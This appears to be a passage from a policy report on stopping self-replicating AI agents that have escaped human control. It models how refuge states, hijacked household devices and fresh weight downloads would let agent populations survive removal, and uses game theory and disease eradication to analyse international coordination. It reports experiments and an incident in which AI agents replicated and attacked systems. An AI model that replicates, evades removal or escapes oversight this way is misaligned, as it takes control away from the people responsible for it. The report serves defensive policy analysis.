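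*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic review of the evidence, is more cautious than either group of experimenters. It examined 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the only two studies of it pointed in opposite directions. However, it considered models available up to mid-2025, before Opus 4.6 came out. Its point about realism will probably remain relevant longer than the rating. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would carry over to the real world, and a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. Researchers can't responsibly release a replicating agent on the internet to see how long it lasts, so whether a population could maintain itself in a refuge may remain a matter of inference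 until a population actually does so.

### What a country would have to provide

A population can last only if it has computing power, electricity, network access and money (unless it steals what it uses), and if nobody removes it. The Palisade figures give a rough idea of the quantities. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, a data-centre chip that costs $1–2 an hour to rent. One copy would have to earn $24–48 a day to pay for its server. Ten thousand copies, each on its own chip, would need $240,000–480,000 a day, or roughly $90–175 million a year.

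Agents on captured machines avoid this expense, but they have to find enough machines. In a country with few data-centre chips, 10,000 copies of this model would not have enough hardware to run on, even if the government did nothing to stop them. If the agents rented servers instead, they would probably have to earn much of the money abroad, where other governments and payment companies could interfere.

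Electricity is less of an obstacle. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 10,000 of them would use up to 4 megawatts, plus cooling. Most national grids could supply that, although frequent blackouts would shut copies down. A TV box uses far less power, and the household pays for it.

Network access matters most if the agents are to spread abroad. The weights of the larger Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, so sending 100 copies a day across the border would require about 1.1 gigabits per second continuously, which might stand out in a small country's traffic. But in some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. Agents that did this would need to send only a small program out of the refuge, because the weights would come from elsewhere.

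A country can shelter a population of agents even if its authorities delete copies, as long as they delete them more slowly than the copies multiply. A government could raid server rooms and publish the number of agents it had deleted while the population within its borders kept growing.

### Unwilling, unable and unaware states

The authorities of a refuge may be unwilling or unable to remove agents, or unaware of them. These cases look alike from abroad because the copies keep running in each. They differ a good deal, however, in what the country could offer the agents and in what might change its behaviour.

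A state may refuse to contain the agents because it gains from them. The Palisade paper notes that state-aligned groups and criminals have reasons to deploy self-replicating agents, including intelligence collection, cyberattacks and sanctions evasion. A government that used agents for these purposes could give them chips, electricity and money that they would otherwise have to find themselves, which might make them more capable than agents in a poor country that merely left them alone. Other governments may gain nothing and still refuse, perhaps because the request comes from a rival.

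A state may be unable to act because it lacks trained investigators, legal power to seize machines, or control over part of its territory. It may also be only partly able to act, if it can clear the data centres in its capital but has no practical way to inspect the television boxes in people's homes. Few rich countries could check every household device either.

An unaware state has not detected the agents, and this could easily happen. In Palisade's experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Palisade cites. At 50 minutes per copy, an unbroken chain could pass through 288 machines in that time. A real chain probably wouldn't get that far, because it would have to succeed at every attempt and always find another suitable target. Detection could also be harder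 because the copies were set up differently and because companies that work with AI routinely make large transfers of model weights. Lack of awareness is not only a problem for poor states, as OpenAI's slow discovery of its own agents' attack showed in July.

Lack of awareness should be the easiest of these conditions to fix, because foreign investigators can tell the government which machines to look at. The government's response then helps show which condition applies. If it promptly deletes the copies, it was probably unaware of them, and if it asks for technicians, it was probably unable to remove them, although a government that profits from agents has an incentive to feign inability. A government that ignores the evidence and turns down help is more likely to be unwilling, but it might instead fear that the technicians would spy, or object on principle to foreigners working in its networks.

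A case from November 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, deliberately built and ran a botnet (a network of infected devices under one operator's control) for financial gain. Outsiders cannot tell from this finding whether Chinese officials knew about the botnet, or could have stopped it if they had known.

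### A model of one refuge and the rest of the world

A simple model shows how much difference a refuge makes. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

Suppose that a refuge holds K copies, as many as its machines can run, and that these create mK new copies a day in the rest of the world. Outside the refuge there are N copies, which multiply at a rate r per day while owners and authorities remove them at a rate k. The outside population then changes each day by:

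mK + rN − kN

If k is larger than r, the population settles at the level where removals balance arrivals and growth:

N = mK / (k − r)

Let K be 10,000 and m be 0.01, so that the refuge sends out 100 copies a day. Let r be 0.14, so that copies outside would double about every five days if nobody removed them, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices. Let k be 0.24, so that a copy lasts about four days on average before someone deletes it. The outside population settles at 100 / (0.24 − 0.14) = 1,000. Starting from zero, it would get halfway there in a week and nine-tenths of the way in a little over three weeks.

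The result is sensitive to how quickly the rest of the world removes copies:

| Removal rate k | Average life of a copy outside | Outside population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 days | Grows until machines run out |
| 0.15 | 6.7 days | 10,000 |
| 0.24 | 4.2 days | 1,000 |
| 0.34 | 2.9 days | 500 |
| 0.64 | 1.6 days | 200 |
| 1.14 | 0.9 days | 100 |

Faster removal shrinks the outside population but never eliminates it, because another 100 copies arrive every day. One refuge is therefore enough to prevent elimination outside its borders as well as inside. If the other governments persuaded the refuge to remove all its copies at once, the 1,000 copies outside would decline by about a tenth each day, and the last would disappear after about ten weeks. But if the refuge missed a single copy, and that copy's descendants also doubled every five days, they could fill the refuge again in about 66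 days.

In the top row of the table, removal is slower than growth, so copies multiply in the rest of the world whether or not there is a refuge, and clearing the refuge would achieve very little. A removal rate of 0.10 is not especially lax, given that the median company in Mandiant's report took ten days just to detect an intrusion. The refuge decides the outcome only if the other countries already remove agents fast enough that the agents would die out if there were no refuge.

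How well a country suppresses the agents depends mostly on its own effort. Suppose the 100 arrivals are split equally between two countries, A and B, with no movement between them. If A removes copies at a rate of 0.64 and B at 0.24, A will have 100 copies and B will have 500. B can reduce its count to 100 by matching A's removal rate, even if the refuge doesn't change its policy.

This independence has a limit, because although a refuge elsewhere does not stop A from suppressing agents, each additional refuge makes it harder. If B let its removal rate slip to 0.10, copies there would multiply until they ran out of machines, making B an unintended second refuge. If B then sent as many copies to A as the original refuge does, A's population would double to 200. To get back to 100, A would have to raise its removal rate from 0.64 to 1.14.

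The model's least realistic assumption is that the rates are constant. Defenders learn to recognise agents, which raises k. Agents might also learn, and a refuge would give them a safe place to do it. If they found better ways of spreading and r rose from 0.14 to 0.20, the outside population in the main example would grow from 1,000 to 2,500, even if the refuge stayed the same size. If r passed 0.24, the other countries would lose control altogether unless they also raised k. The word "evolving" in the CNAS description of sovereign agents points to this possibility. There is little evidence on how fast agents could improve without a developer's help, but that speed may matter more than the number of copies a refuge can hold.

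### Refuges with too little computing power

The countries least able to remove agents may also have the fewest computers for them to run on. If so, the refuges that worry people most would hardly matter.

For suppression, this objection is largely right. In the model, the outside population is proportional to K. Other things being equal, a refuge with 100 copies instead of 10,000 would maintain 10 copies in the rest of the world, and a refuge with 10 copies would maintain an average of one. In that last case, if arrivals, copying and deletions occurred at random at the same average rates, the rest of the world would have no agents on slightly more than half of all days. Governments could reasonably treat that as a nuisance and spend their money on something else.

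Those ten copies would still prevent elimination, and the population could grow back from them if the other countries relaxed their efforts or the refuge acquired more machines.

A shortage of computing power limits both the quality and the number of agents. If Watkins is right about what a model like Mythos requires, a country without large data centres could not currently shelter agents of that kind. It might still shelter a smaller model such as Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on the most powerful consumer graphics cards, according to the Palisade paper. A few gaming computers could therefore keep a population running.

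Agents in a poor country could also try to use computers elsewhere. Researchers at CleverHans built an AI-driven worm that spread through a network of servers, workstations and household devices. The weaker devices sent their reasoning queries to captured machines with suitable chips. If agents in a refuge depended on foreign machines in this way, the refuge alone would not sustain them. Owners abroad could find and clean the captured computers, which would leave the devices in the refuge with nowhere to send their queries.

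The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether small models can soon manage every step by themselves on cheap hardware, as Zhou and Freeman expect. If they can, a country's stock of data-centre chips will be a poor predictor of whether it can shelter agents, although it will still affect how capable those agents are.

### Agents that need no refuge

A more serious objection is that agents may not need an uncooperative country. Badly secured devices exist in every country, and a population spread thinly across them could survive even if every government wanted it gone.

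The XCPE botnet shows how widely such devices are distributed. It consisted of more than 1.3 million TV boxes and rented out their owners' internet connections to strangers without the owners' knowledge, according to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026). *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (Slashdot, 2026) reports infected boxes in more than 200 countries and territories. Experts who took part in the takedown expected it to cut the operators off from more than 10 million other compromised systems, including karaoke machines and healthcare devices. If a model needed 15 boxes, as in Anthropic's experiment, 1.3 million could in principle hold about 87,000 copies, though the copies would be slow and nobody has shown that so many boxes could work together in this way.

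The two-region model gives the same answer for a scattered population as for a concentrated one. Suppose there is no refuge, but 200 countries each have 50 copies on devices that nobody ever inspects, for a total of 10,000. If these produce new copies on inspected machines at the same rate as before, the population on those machines will again settle at 1,000. Forcing one of the 200 countries to clean up completely would remove only half a percent of the hidden copies.

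One country that shelters agents is enough to prevent their elimination, but agents may also survive without such a refuge. If they were scattered around the world, the weakest link would be the devices nobody looks after. Every country would have some, so pressuring a single government would be misdirected.

Such a population would not necessarily be impossible to remove. Google and its partners disrupted XCPE worldwide without anyone having to visit 1.3 million homes. Google took legal action against the domains and servers that Videostrong used to control the boxes. Agents that rely on a larger model elsewhere would have a similar central point, unlike agents that carry their own model. Critics of the Anthropic experiments complained that the controlling model was outside the boxes, but that would help defenders in a real outbreak.

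Manufacturers are another point of control. A manufacturer that issues security updates can reach its devices in every country where it has sold them, whatever the local authorities do. A single manufacturer can also spread infection, as Videostrong did when it shipped boxes that were already infected. A government that allows its factories to export insecure devices could therefore make containment harder everywhere without sheltering any agents itself.

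ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make it harder for replicators to spread through systems, and to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". This means aiming for suppression without counting on elimination. That seems sensible while most countries would struggle to remove copies faster than they spread, because the agents would then survive even if the most reluctant government cooperated fully. That government's choice would become decisive only after the others had secured their own neglected machines.

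## How states choose their effort when the lowest contributor sets the result

A country can usually free-ride on a public good by contributing less and still benefiting from what others provide. Under the weakest-link rule it gains little by doing this, because a country that contributes less than all the others lowers the level of the good for everyone, including itself.

Suppose that each of three identical countries has a payoff of 5 times the amount of the good minus half the square of its own effort, so each further unit of effort subtracts more than the last. Under summation, where efforts add up, each country acting alone stops at an effort of 5. All three would do better at 15 each, because every unit benefits all of them. But an agreement to provide 15 each would be hard to keep, because a country that cut its effort to 5 while the others stayed at 15 would raise its own payoff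 from 112.5 to 162.5. Under weakest link, where the lowest effort sets the amount of the good, 5 each is best for the group and for every member. A country that cut its effort from 5 to 4 would lower its own payoff from 12.5 to 12.

Hirshleifer expected people to supply weakest-link goods efficiently. His argument deals with free-riding, but two other problems remain. A country may be willing to do its share but doubt that the others will do theirs, and if they don't, its effort would achieve nothing. Or it may want less of the good than the others do.

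### A game with three countries

Countries A, B and C show both problems if their stakes differ. The numbers here are invented. Country i gains bᵢ for each unit of the lowest effort and pays half the square of its own effort:

payoff of i = bᵢ × min(x_A, x_B, x_C) − xᵢ²/2

Let bᵢ be 8 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C. If all three make the same effort Q, country i receives bᵢQ − Q²/2. Raising Q slightly adds bᵢ per unit to this amount and subtracts Q per unit, so the country wants Q to rise until it equals bᵢ. A therefore prefers a common level of 8, B prefers 6 and C prefers 1.

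An equilibrium is a set of efforts that no country would want to change alone. No country will do more than the lowest contributor, because the extra effort would use resources without raising the common level, so all three efforts are equal in equilibrium. Since no country can raise the common level alone, a country could only gain by cutting its effort. At a common level of 3, C saves 3 per unit by cutting and loses only 1, so it cuts its effort to 1 and the others follow. At a common level of 0.6, C would save 0.6 per unit and lose 1, so it keeps its effort unchanged, and A and B have even more reason to do the same. The equilibria are the common levels from 0 to 1.

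The best level for the three states together is Q = 5, which maximizes their total payoff, 15Q − 1.5Q².

| Common level | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | −7.5 | 37.5 |

If the countries mistrust one another, they can get stuck at any effort level between 0 and 1. All three, including C, would prefer 1, but each will make that effort only if it expects the other two to do the same. However much they trust one another, they will not go above 1, because C is less willing than the others. In this example, overcoming mistrust is worth up to 13.5, and overcoming C's reluctance is worth another 24. Moving from 1 to 5 would leave C worse off by 8, so C will refuse unless someone makes up the loss.

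### What groups do in the laboratory

Economists have tested Hirshleifer's prediction by paying people to play such games. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. Their two-player experiments strongly confirmed this when subjects moved one after another, but subjects who had to choose at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, report that the prediction also does fairly well with three players, but that with four or more, contributions typically fall quickly to the minimum.

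The best-known evidence of this collapse comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another, and after each round they learned the lowest choice in their group. Each received $0.60, plus $0.20 for every unit of the lowest effort, minus $0.10 for every unit of their own. Each member earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned $0.10.

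| Who played together | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 people | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Some of the same groups | Nothing | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by the fifth round |
| The same groups again | 10 cents | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Fixed pairs | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
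| Pairs re-matched every round | 10 cents | No clear trend |

The students evidently understood the game, because nearly all of them chose the highest effort once effort was free. But that success did not help them when the cost returned. Playing in small groups was not enough either, since only students who kept the same partner reached the highest effort.

High effort is harder to justify in a larger group because it requires more confidence in each of the other members. Suppose everyone else will choose either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 then has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, you need to be more than 50% confident in that person. With 14 others who decide independently, you need to be about 95% confident in each of them. With 200 countries and the same payoffs, a government would have to be about 99.7%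 confident in every other government.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006) conclude in *When and Why?*, a survey of the experiments, that failure to coordinate is probably the exception both in the laboratory and outside it, though they accept that other researchers have reproduced the collapse in groups as small as six. In the studies they review, groups did better when the best outcome paid more, when effort cost less, and when there were more rounds or people could change their effort in smaller steps. Leadership helps less reliably. Cartwright and colleagues let one member of a four-player group choose publicly before the rest. Some groups followed their leader to high effort, but most did poorly, whether or not the leader had volunteered. The researchers attribute this more to the leaders than to the followers.

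### When nobody knows how much is enough

The students in Van Huyck's experiments knew exactly what each level of effort would bring. But each government trying to eliminate agents would have to remove copies faster than they multiply, without knowing how fast they were multiplying.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) studied a game of this form with 580 university students in Vienna. They played in groups of ten, and each player had 20 tokens. Each token contributed earned every member of the group 5 cents. It cost the contributor 10 cents if it was among their first ten and 50 cents after that. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under weakest link, each member had to reach the threshold individually, while under summation the group's total had to reach a threshold ten times as high. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per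 person, others knew only that it lay between 14 and 16, and others only that it lay between 10 and 20. Before the round reported here, members could propose a group total and pledge their own contribution, but neither was binding.

| Rule | Threshold known | Between 14 and 16 per person | Between 10 and 20 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Summation | 60% | 74% | 50% |

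The percentages are the groups' average chances of reaching the threshold. With a known threshold, weakest-link groups did better than summation groups, which is consistent with Hirshleifer's argument. Ninety-nine percent of their members gave at least 15 tokens. When the threshold was most uncertain, their chances fell to 15%, even though the average contribution hardly changed. The 5% of members who gave nothing caused this drop. At that rate, a random group of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one such person. In fact, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because someone had given less than the lowest possible threshold.

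In an earlier round without pledges, weakest-link groups had a 30% chance of success with a known threshold and 2% with the widest uncertainty. Pledging tripled the first figure and raised the second to 15%, which is still low for people who had just told one another what they intended to do.

The evidence for collapse under weakest link is stronger than the evidence for a contrast with summation. Each treatment had only eight or ten groups, and two earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty also led to collapse under summation, with success falling from 80% to 7% in one of them. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their students may have done better because they mostly kept their pledges.

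### From students to states

The players in these games all had the same stakes, so mistrust alone was enough to make them fail. States would face the same mistrust, as well as any disagreement about how much containment is worth.

The effect of group size carries over best to governments, because it depends on arithmetic and not on who the players are. If each of 200 governments had an independent 5% chance of doing nothing, the chance that all of them would act is about one in 28,500. The true chance could be much higher, because governments influence each other's decisions by watching their neighbours, consulting allies and putting pressure on those who lag.

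The laboratory percentages are unlikely to carry over to governments. Students played for small sums over an hour or two and could not inspect, reward or punish one another. Governments can do all three, and they can raise their efforts in small steps over years, which Devetag and Ortmann's survey suggests would help. But after each round of Van Huyck's experiments, every student learned the lowest effort in the group, while a government would often not know which country was doing least, or whether that country had tried. Governments' promises are also less reliable, because the ministry that makes a pledge may not control the police or the hosting companies that have to carry it out.

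Even a weak international institution might reduce mistrust. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, let players form institutions that could act only if every member agreed. Players formed them and contributed more as a result, though still less than would have been best. Unanimity has a further drawback when members want different things. In the three-country game, an institution that needs C's consent can bring everyone up to 1, which is a gain if they were at 0, but it cannot get them any higher without some payment to C.

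### Treaties between unequal countries

In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (working paper 2016, journal article 2020), Caparrós and Finus ask which treaties would hold without anyone to enforce them. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the contributions that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

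Identical countries need no treaty, since they already want the same level. Among unequal countries that cannot pay one another, any treaty that improves on having none is unstable, because it has to include the least willing country, which would be better off outside it. Climate agreements, which follow the summation rule, also struggle to keep members, but a country leaves them to benefit from others' emissions cuts without making its own. A country leaves a weakest-link treaty because it wants a lower level of the good for everyone.

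If countries can pay one another, Caparrós and Finus prove that at least one stable treaty raises the level, though it need not include everyone. To test a treaty, they compare each member's payoff inside it with what that member would get by leaving alone. If these differences add up to zero or more, some division of the money keeps everybody in. For a treaty among A, B and C at the best level of 5, the test gives:

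| Country that leaves | Level afterwards | Payoff inside | Payoff after leaving | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 27.5 | 21.875 | 5.625 |
| B | 4.5 | 17.5 | 16.875 | 0.625 |
| C | 1 | −7.5 | 0.5 | −8 |

The last column adds up to −1.75, so the treaty fails, even though it would make the three countries better off by 24 in total. B has little reason to stay because A and C would still agree on 4.5 without it. A and B would each like the other to pay C, so they now free-ride on the payments instead of on the effort itself.

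A treaty between A and C alone does pass the test. It sets the level of effort at 4.5, and B matches that level without contributing to any payment. Total welfare is 37.125, almost as high as the maximum of 37.5. In this example, one determined country can do nearly as well by dealing directly with the reluctant one as through a treaty that everyone signs.

The result depends heavily on how preferences differ. A treaty is easier to keep when most countries want roughly the treaty's level and one wants much more, because that country can compensate the others cheaply. A single country far below the rest makes a treaty fragile. Suppose the preferred levels were 7, 4 and 4 instead of 8, 6 and 1. The best common level would still be 5, and a treaty among all three would now be stable. But it would add only 1.5 to total welfare, because the countries would have reached 4 without it. Caparrós and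 Finus (2020) conclude more generally that the differences that make agreements stable tend to go with small gains. If one country is reluctant to contain AI agents and so leaves them a refuge, the situation looks more like 8, 6 and 1, where an agreement would add much more to welfare but the low outlier makes it hard to keep.

### Countries that do not know one another's costs

In the game so far, A knows that C will stop at 1, but real governments have to guess what others will do. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest-link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) analyses what happens when each participant knows its own costs but not the others'. An earlier draft, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011), introduces the problem through an example in which two countries try to keep a common enemy from acquiring advanced weapons. The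 enemy will go to the less guarded source, and each country has intelligence about the threat that the other has not seen.

Uncertainty of this kind reduces effort even among willing countries. Suppose two countries each gain 8 from each unit of the lowest effort, but each sees a 50% chance that the other gains only 1 and will therefore stop at 1. Any effort above 1 has an even chance of achieving nothing, so a further unit is worth 4 on average instead of 8, and each country stops at 4. If they had known each other's gains, both could have gone to 8, and each would have received a net 32 instead of 24.

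States could solve this by talking, and in this game they have no reason to lie. A country that gains only 1 would win nothing by pretending to gain 8, because its own low effort would still set the level. Barbieri and Malueg find that when participants can state their exact costs, honest exchange is an equilibrium and leaves them as well off as if they had known each other's costs from the start. If they can send only a rough signal, such as whether their situation is favourable, they no longer report honestly and talk may be useless. Intelligence services tend to share conclusions and withhold the evidence, so their messages may be this rough.

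Honesty would also be harder in two situations outside the model. If A can pay reluctant countries, a willing country has a reason to pretend to be reluctant. And if A tells C how dangerous the agents are, C has reason to doubt the warning, because A wants C to do more than C would choose and would benefit from exaggerating.

### Why a state might be the least willing

So far a number has stood for C's reluctance. A real state might be reluctant because it considers the danger low, faces high costs, is distrustful or has something to gain from the agents. The reasons below are partly inferences from states' positions on AI in general.

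In the game, low perceived danger and high costs both reduce a country's preferred effort. If a country's cost is c times half the square of its effort, its preferred level is b divided by c. A country that values containment at 6, as B does, but has six times the costs will stop at 1, just like C. Persuasion might move a country that underestimates the danger, but one that already recognizes the danger and faces high costs needs help lowering them. Barbieri and Malueg's results suggest that such help can be widely useful, since lower expected costs for even one participant benefit all of them.

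An analysis by the London policy institute Chatham House from before the July 2026 incident found evidence of both causes. It said AI was still a peripheral concern for decision-makers and diplomats were largely unaware of its implications. On costs, it noted that regulators generally lack the computing power, staff and legal authority to examine advanced models independently. Britain initially committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute, which according to Chatham House is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. If rich states find supervision this difficult, a state with only a handful of computer crime investigators will find it harder.

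Chatham House expected attention to grow and thought that durable international rules might come only after a crisis. The game suggests that a crisis helps only if it makes the least willing country more willing to act. If the attack on Hugging Face had raised A's b from 8 to 12, the highest equilibrium would still be 1, whereas raising C's b from 1 to 2 would raise it to 2.

#### The positions of the United States and China

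Chatham House saw little prospect of the two leading AI powers accepting enforceable agreements. It thought the United States, which hosts many of the largest AI companies, had no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and the administration preferred not to do even that. China could not accept verification that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both countries also feared losing a race that they believed would give the winner a lasting strategic advantage.

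These positions affect the tasks of containment differently. American reluctance matters most for preventing a first release, because the rules that would burden American companies are those that slow or inspect laboratories. Washington might still act against escaped agents on American servers, since they would threaten its own companies and government. China could likewise delete every copy on its territory without admitting foreign inspectors, but it would have difficulty proving that it had. Other governments would have to take its word, and in a weakest-link game their doubts would lower their own efforts. A country that refuses verification can therefore do harm even if it is doing all it should to contain the agents.

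Other countries have their own reasons to hold back. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology, and Chatham House found that they put access to it ahead of regulation. The European Union, under pressure from industry and worried about an American backlash, shifted its emphasis from safety to competitiveness. These governments will do little about escaped agents if they would rather spend money and political effort on something else.

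#### Distrust of the states that ask

A government may also suspect that a request to inspect its machines is a cover for spying. The countries most likely to ask are home to the companies that build the most capable models, so a government might reasonably wonder why it should search its data centres because of another country's mistake while that country declines to regulate the company responsible.

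Shared evidence could help, but Chatham House argues that countries increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence and who has the authority to assess it. The companies that build advanced models also own much of the information about what those models can do. In the game, a country that rejects the evidence acts as if its b were low, even if the agents threaten it as much as any other country.

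#### Income and leverage

Some states might prefer to have the agents around because they would pay to rent computers. The rent from 10,000 copies, at up to $175 million a year, would be trivial for a large economy but noticeable for a small country's hosting industry and the officials who tax or protect it. The agents' other spending, and any share of what they stole, would add to this income. No government is known to earn money this way, but the incentive would exist as soon as agents could pay.

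A state might also shelter agents to gain leverage. Because elimination requires every country's cooperation, the last holdout can ask for something in return, such as an end to sanctions, even if it neither controls the agents nor approves of them. The more the other countries want elimination, the more the holdout's cooperation is worth, so publicizing the danger could make it hold out longer.

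Income and leverage can make b negative, and then the optimistic result no longer holds. Suppose that C loses 2 for every unit by which the common level rises, while A and B gain 8 and 6. C's best effort is then zero whatever the others do. A and B can't raise the minimum by themselves, so they stop too, and the only equilibrium is zero effort by all three. Cooperation was expected because a state that cut its effort would harm itself, but this is no longer true of C. Better information and more trust make no difference, because C already understands the situation and would still choose zero.

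The three states together still do best at a common level of 4, so C's refusal still leaves the group worse off. Zero would be best for the group only if C lost more than 14 per unit, which is A and B's combined gain per unit. But C would be 16 worse off at 4 than at zero, and it has no reason to accept that loss for the others' benefit.

A and B would still protect their own networks, but elimination would require them to bargain with or coerce a state with a negative b, rather than just coordinate with it.

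## Disease eradication as a test of weakest-link cooperation

Governments have more experience with disease eradication than with any other weakest-link good. A disease is gone only when the last country stops its transmission, and until then it can return to any other country. (Epidemiologists use "eradication" for zero cases worldwide and "elimination" for zero cases in one country. For agents, this report still uses "elimination" to mean zero everywhere.) Most eradication campaigns have failed. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of the field, counts two successes, smallpox in people and rinderpest in cattle. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed.

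### Barrett's eradication game

Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, asks whether countries that consider only their own interests would eradicate a disease. The model starts from the basic reproductive rate, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population has immunity, the number falls to (1 − p)R₀. The disease dies out once this is below one, so a country must immunise at least this share of its people:

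p_c = 1 − 1/R₀

Polio's R₀ is about 6, so about 83% of a population must be immune to stop its spread. Eradication requires every country where the disease circulates to reach that threshold, so success depends on the country with the lowest immunity rate.

The reward for finishing is unusually large, because once the disease is gone everywhere, everyone can stop vaccinating. An example with invented figures shows how this affects the last country. A disease survives only in countries C and D. A and B are free of it, but each spends $50 million a year on vaccination to stay that way. Keeping the disease at a tolerable level costs C $10 million a year in vaccine and illness. C could stop transmission with a single campaign costing $150 million. If D still had the disease, C would then have to spend $12 million a year to keep it out, but if D had already stopped it, C would have nothing more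 to pay. At an interest rate of 5%, a cost that recurs every year forever is equivalent to 20 times that amount today. C's total costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| C's choice | If the campaign costs 150 | If the campaign costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Stop it while D still has it | 390 | 540 |
| Stop it after D has done so | 150 | 300 |

With the cheaper campaign, C will stop the disease if D does and live with it if D does not. This gives two equilibria, and trust is enough to reach the better one. With the more expensive campaign, C refuses even if every other country has stopped the disease, although its refusal costs A and B the equivalent of $1 billion each. Barrett's main result is that eradication can be well worth the expense for the world as a whole but may not be for the last country, which counts only its own benefit.

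D's success can even make C less willing to eradicate the disease, because fewer infections arrive from abroad once D is clear. If that cut C's annual cost from $10 million to $6 million, living with the disease would cost C $120 million in total, and C would then refuse the cheaper campaign too. On Hirshleifer's island, by contrast, a neighbour's higher dike never gave the owner of the lowest one a reason to build less.

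In Barrett's model, all countries are identical, so there is no equilibrium in which some are free of the disease and others are infected. Real countries differ, and many have eliminated a disease at home while it continued elsewhere.

### Smallpox

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959 but provided little money. Miller, Barrett and Henderson report in *Control and Eradication* that some 30 countries stopped transmission over the next seven years, but the disease persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. In 1967 WHO began an intensified programme with a ten-year target and an annual budget of $2.4 million, which member states paid according to WHO's usual scale of contributions.

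That budget, about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, passed by only two votes. Barrett reports that donors gave a total of less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. The whole campaign is usually estimated to have cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds. The United States was spending about $150 million a year on smallpox vaccination at home in the late 1960s, so it could have paid for the entire campaign and recovered the money within two years of ending vaccination.

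*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) finds this hard to explain. Some countries could not stop smallpox without help from others, but theory suggests that free-riding should not have threatened that help either, since the benefits were more than 400 times the costs (the earlier paper put the ratio at about 90). *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises Barrett's explanation as free-riding among the rich countries that WHO asked for money, so even a very high return evidently does not guarantee funding.

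The smallpox campaign succeeded with so few resources partly because it found a way to use less vaccine. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for the whole population. He asked missionaries with radios where the cases were, and the team vaccinated the people around each one. Transmission in the region stopped within about six months, with around half the population still unvaccinated. This approach, known as surveillance and ring vaccination, replaced the attempt to vaccinate everybody. In India, from 1973, more than 100,000 workers searched for cases house by house, and the programme paid rewards to people who reported one.

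Ring vaccination suited smallpox because nearly every case produced a visible rash, patients rarely infected others before it appeared, and vaccination within a few days of exposure usually still worked. The next round of infections came about two weeks later, so a team had time to arrive by road. The vaccine also withstood heat, so teams did not need to carry refrigerators.

Wars delayed the campaign to eradicate smallpox but did not stop it. East Pakistan had been free of the disease for more than a year when refugees from the war of 1971 began returning from camps in India and brought it back to what was now Bangladesh. In Ethiopia, armed groups kidnapped some of the health workers, but the teams kept working. A Bangladeshi child, Rahima Banu, had the last natural case of the deadlier form in October 1975. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, had the last natural case of either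 form in October 1977, while Somalia was at war with Ethiopia. The following year the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, still hold samples.

### Polio

The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988 and was supposed to take 12 years. *Challenges to global measles eradication* finds that the polio campaign has done far worse than the smallpox campaign, and that its missed deadlines and cost overruns have made donors reluctant to support measles eradication. The failure to eradicate malaria had discouraged smallpox donors in the same way.

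Polio is hard to detect because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. A single paralysed child may mean that hundreds of others carry the virus. Vaccination teams cannot target the areas around cases they do not know about, so they must vaccinate nearly all young children repeatedly. This requires the consent of millions of parents and of whoever controls the roads.

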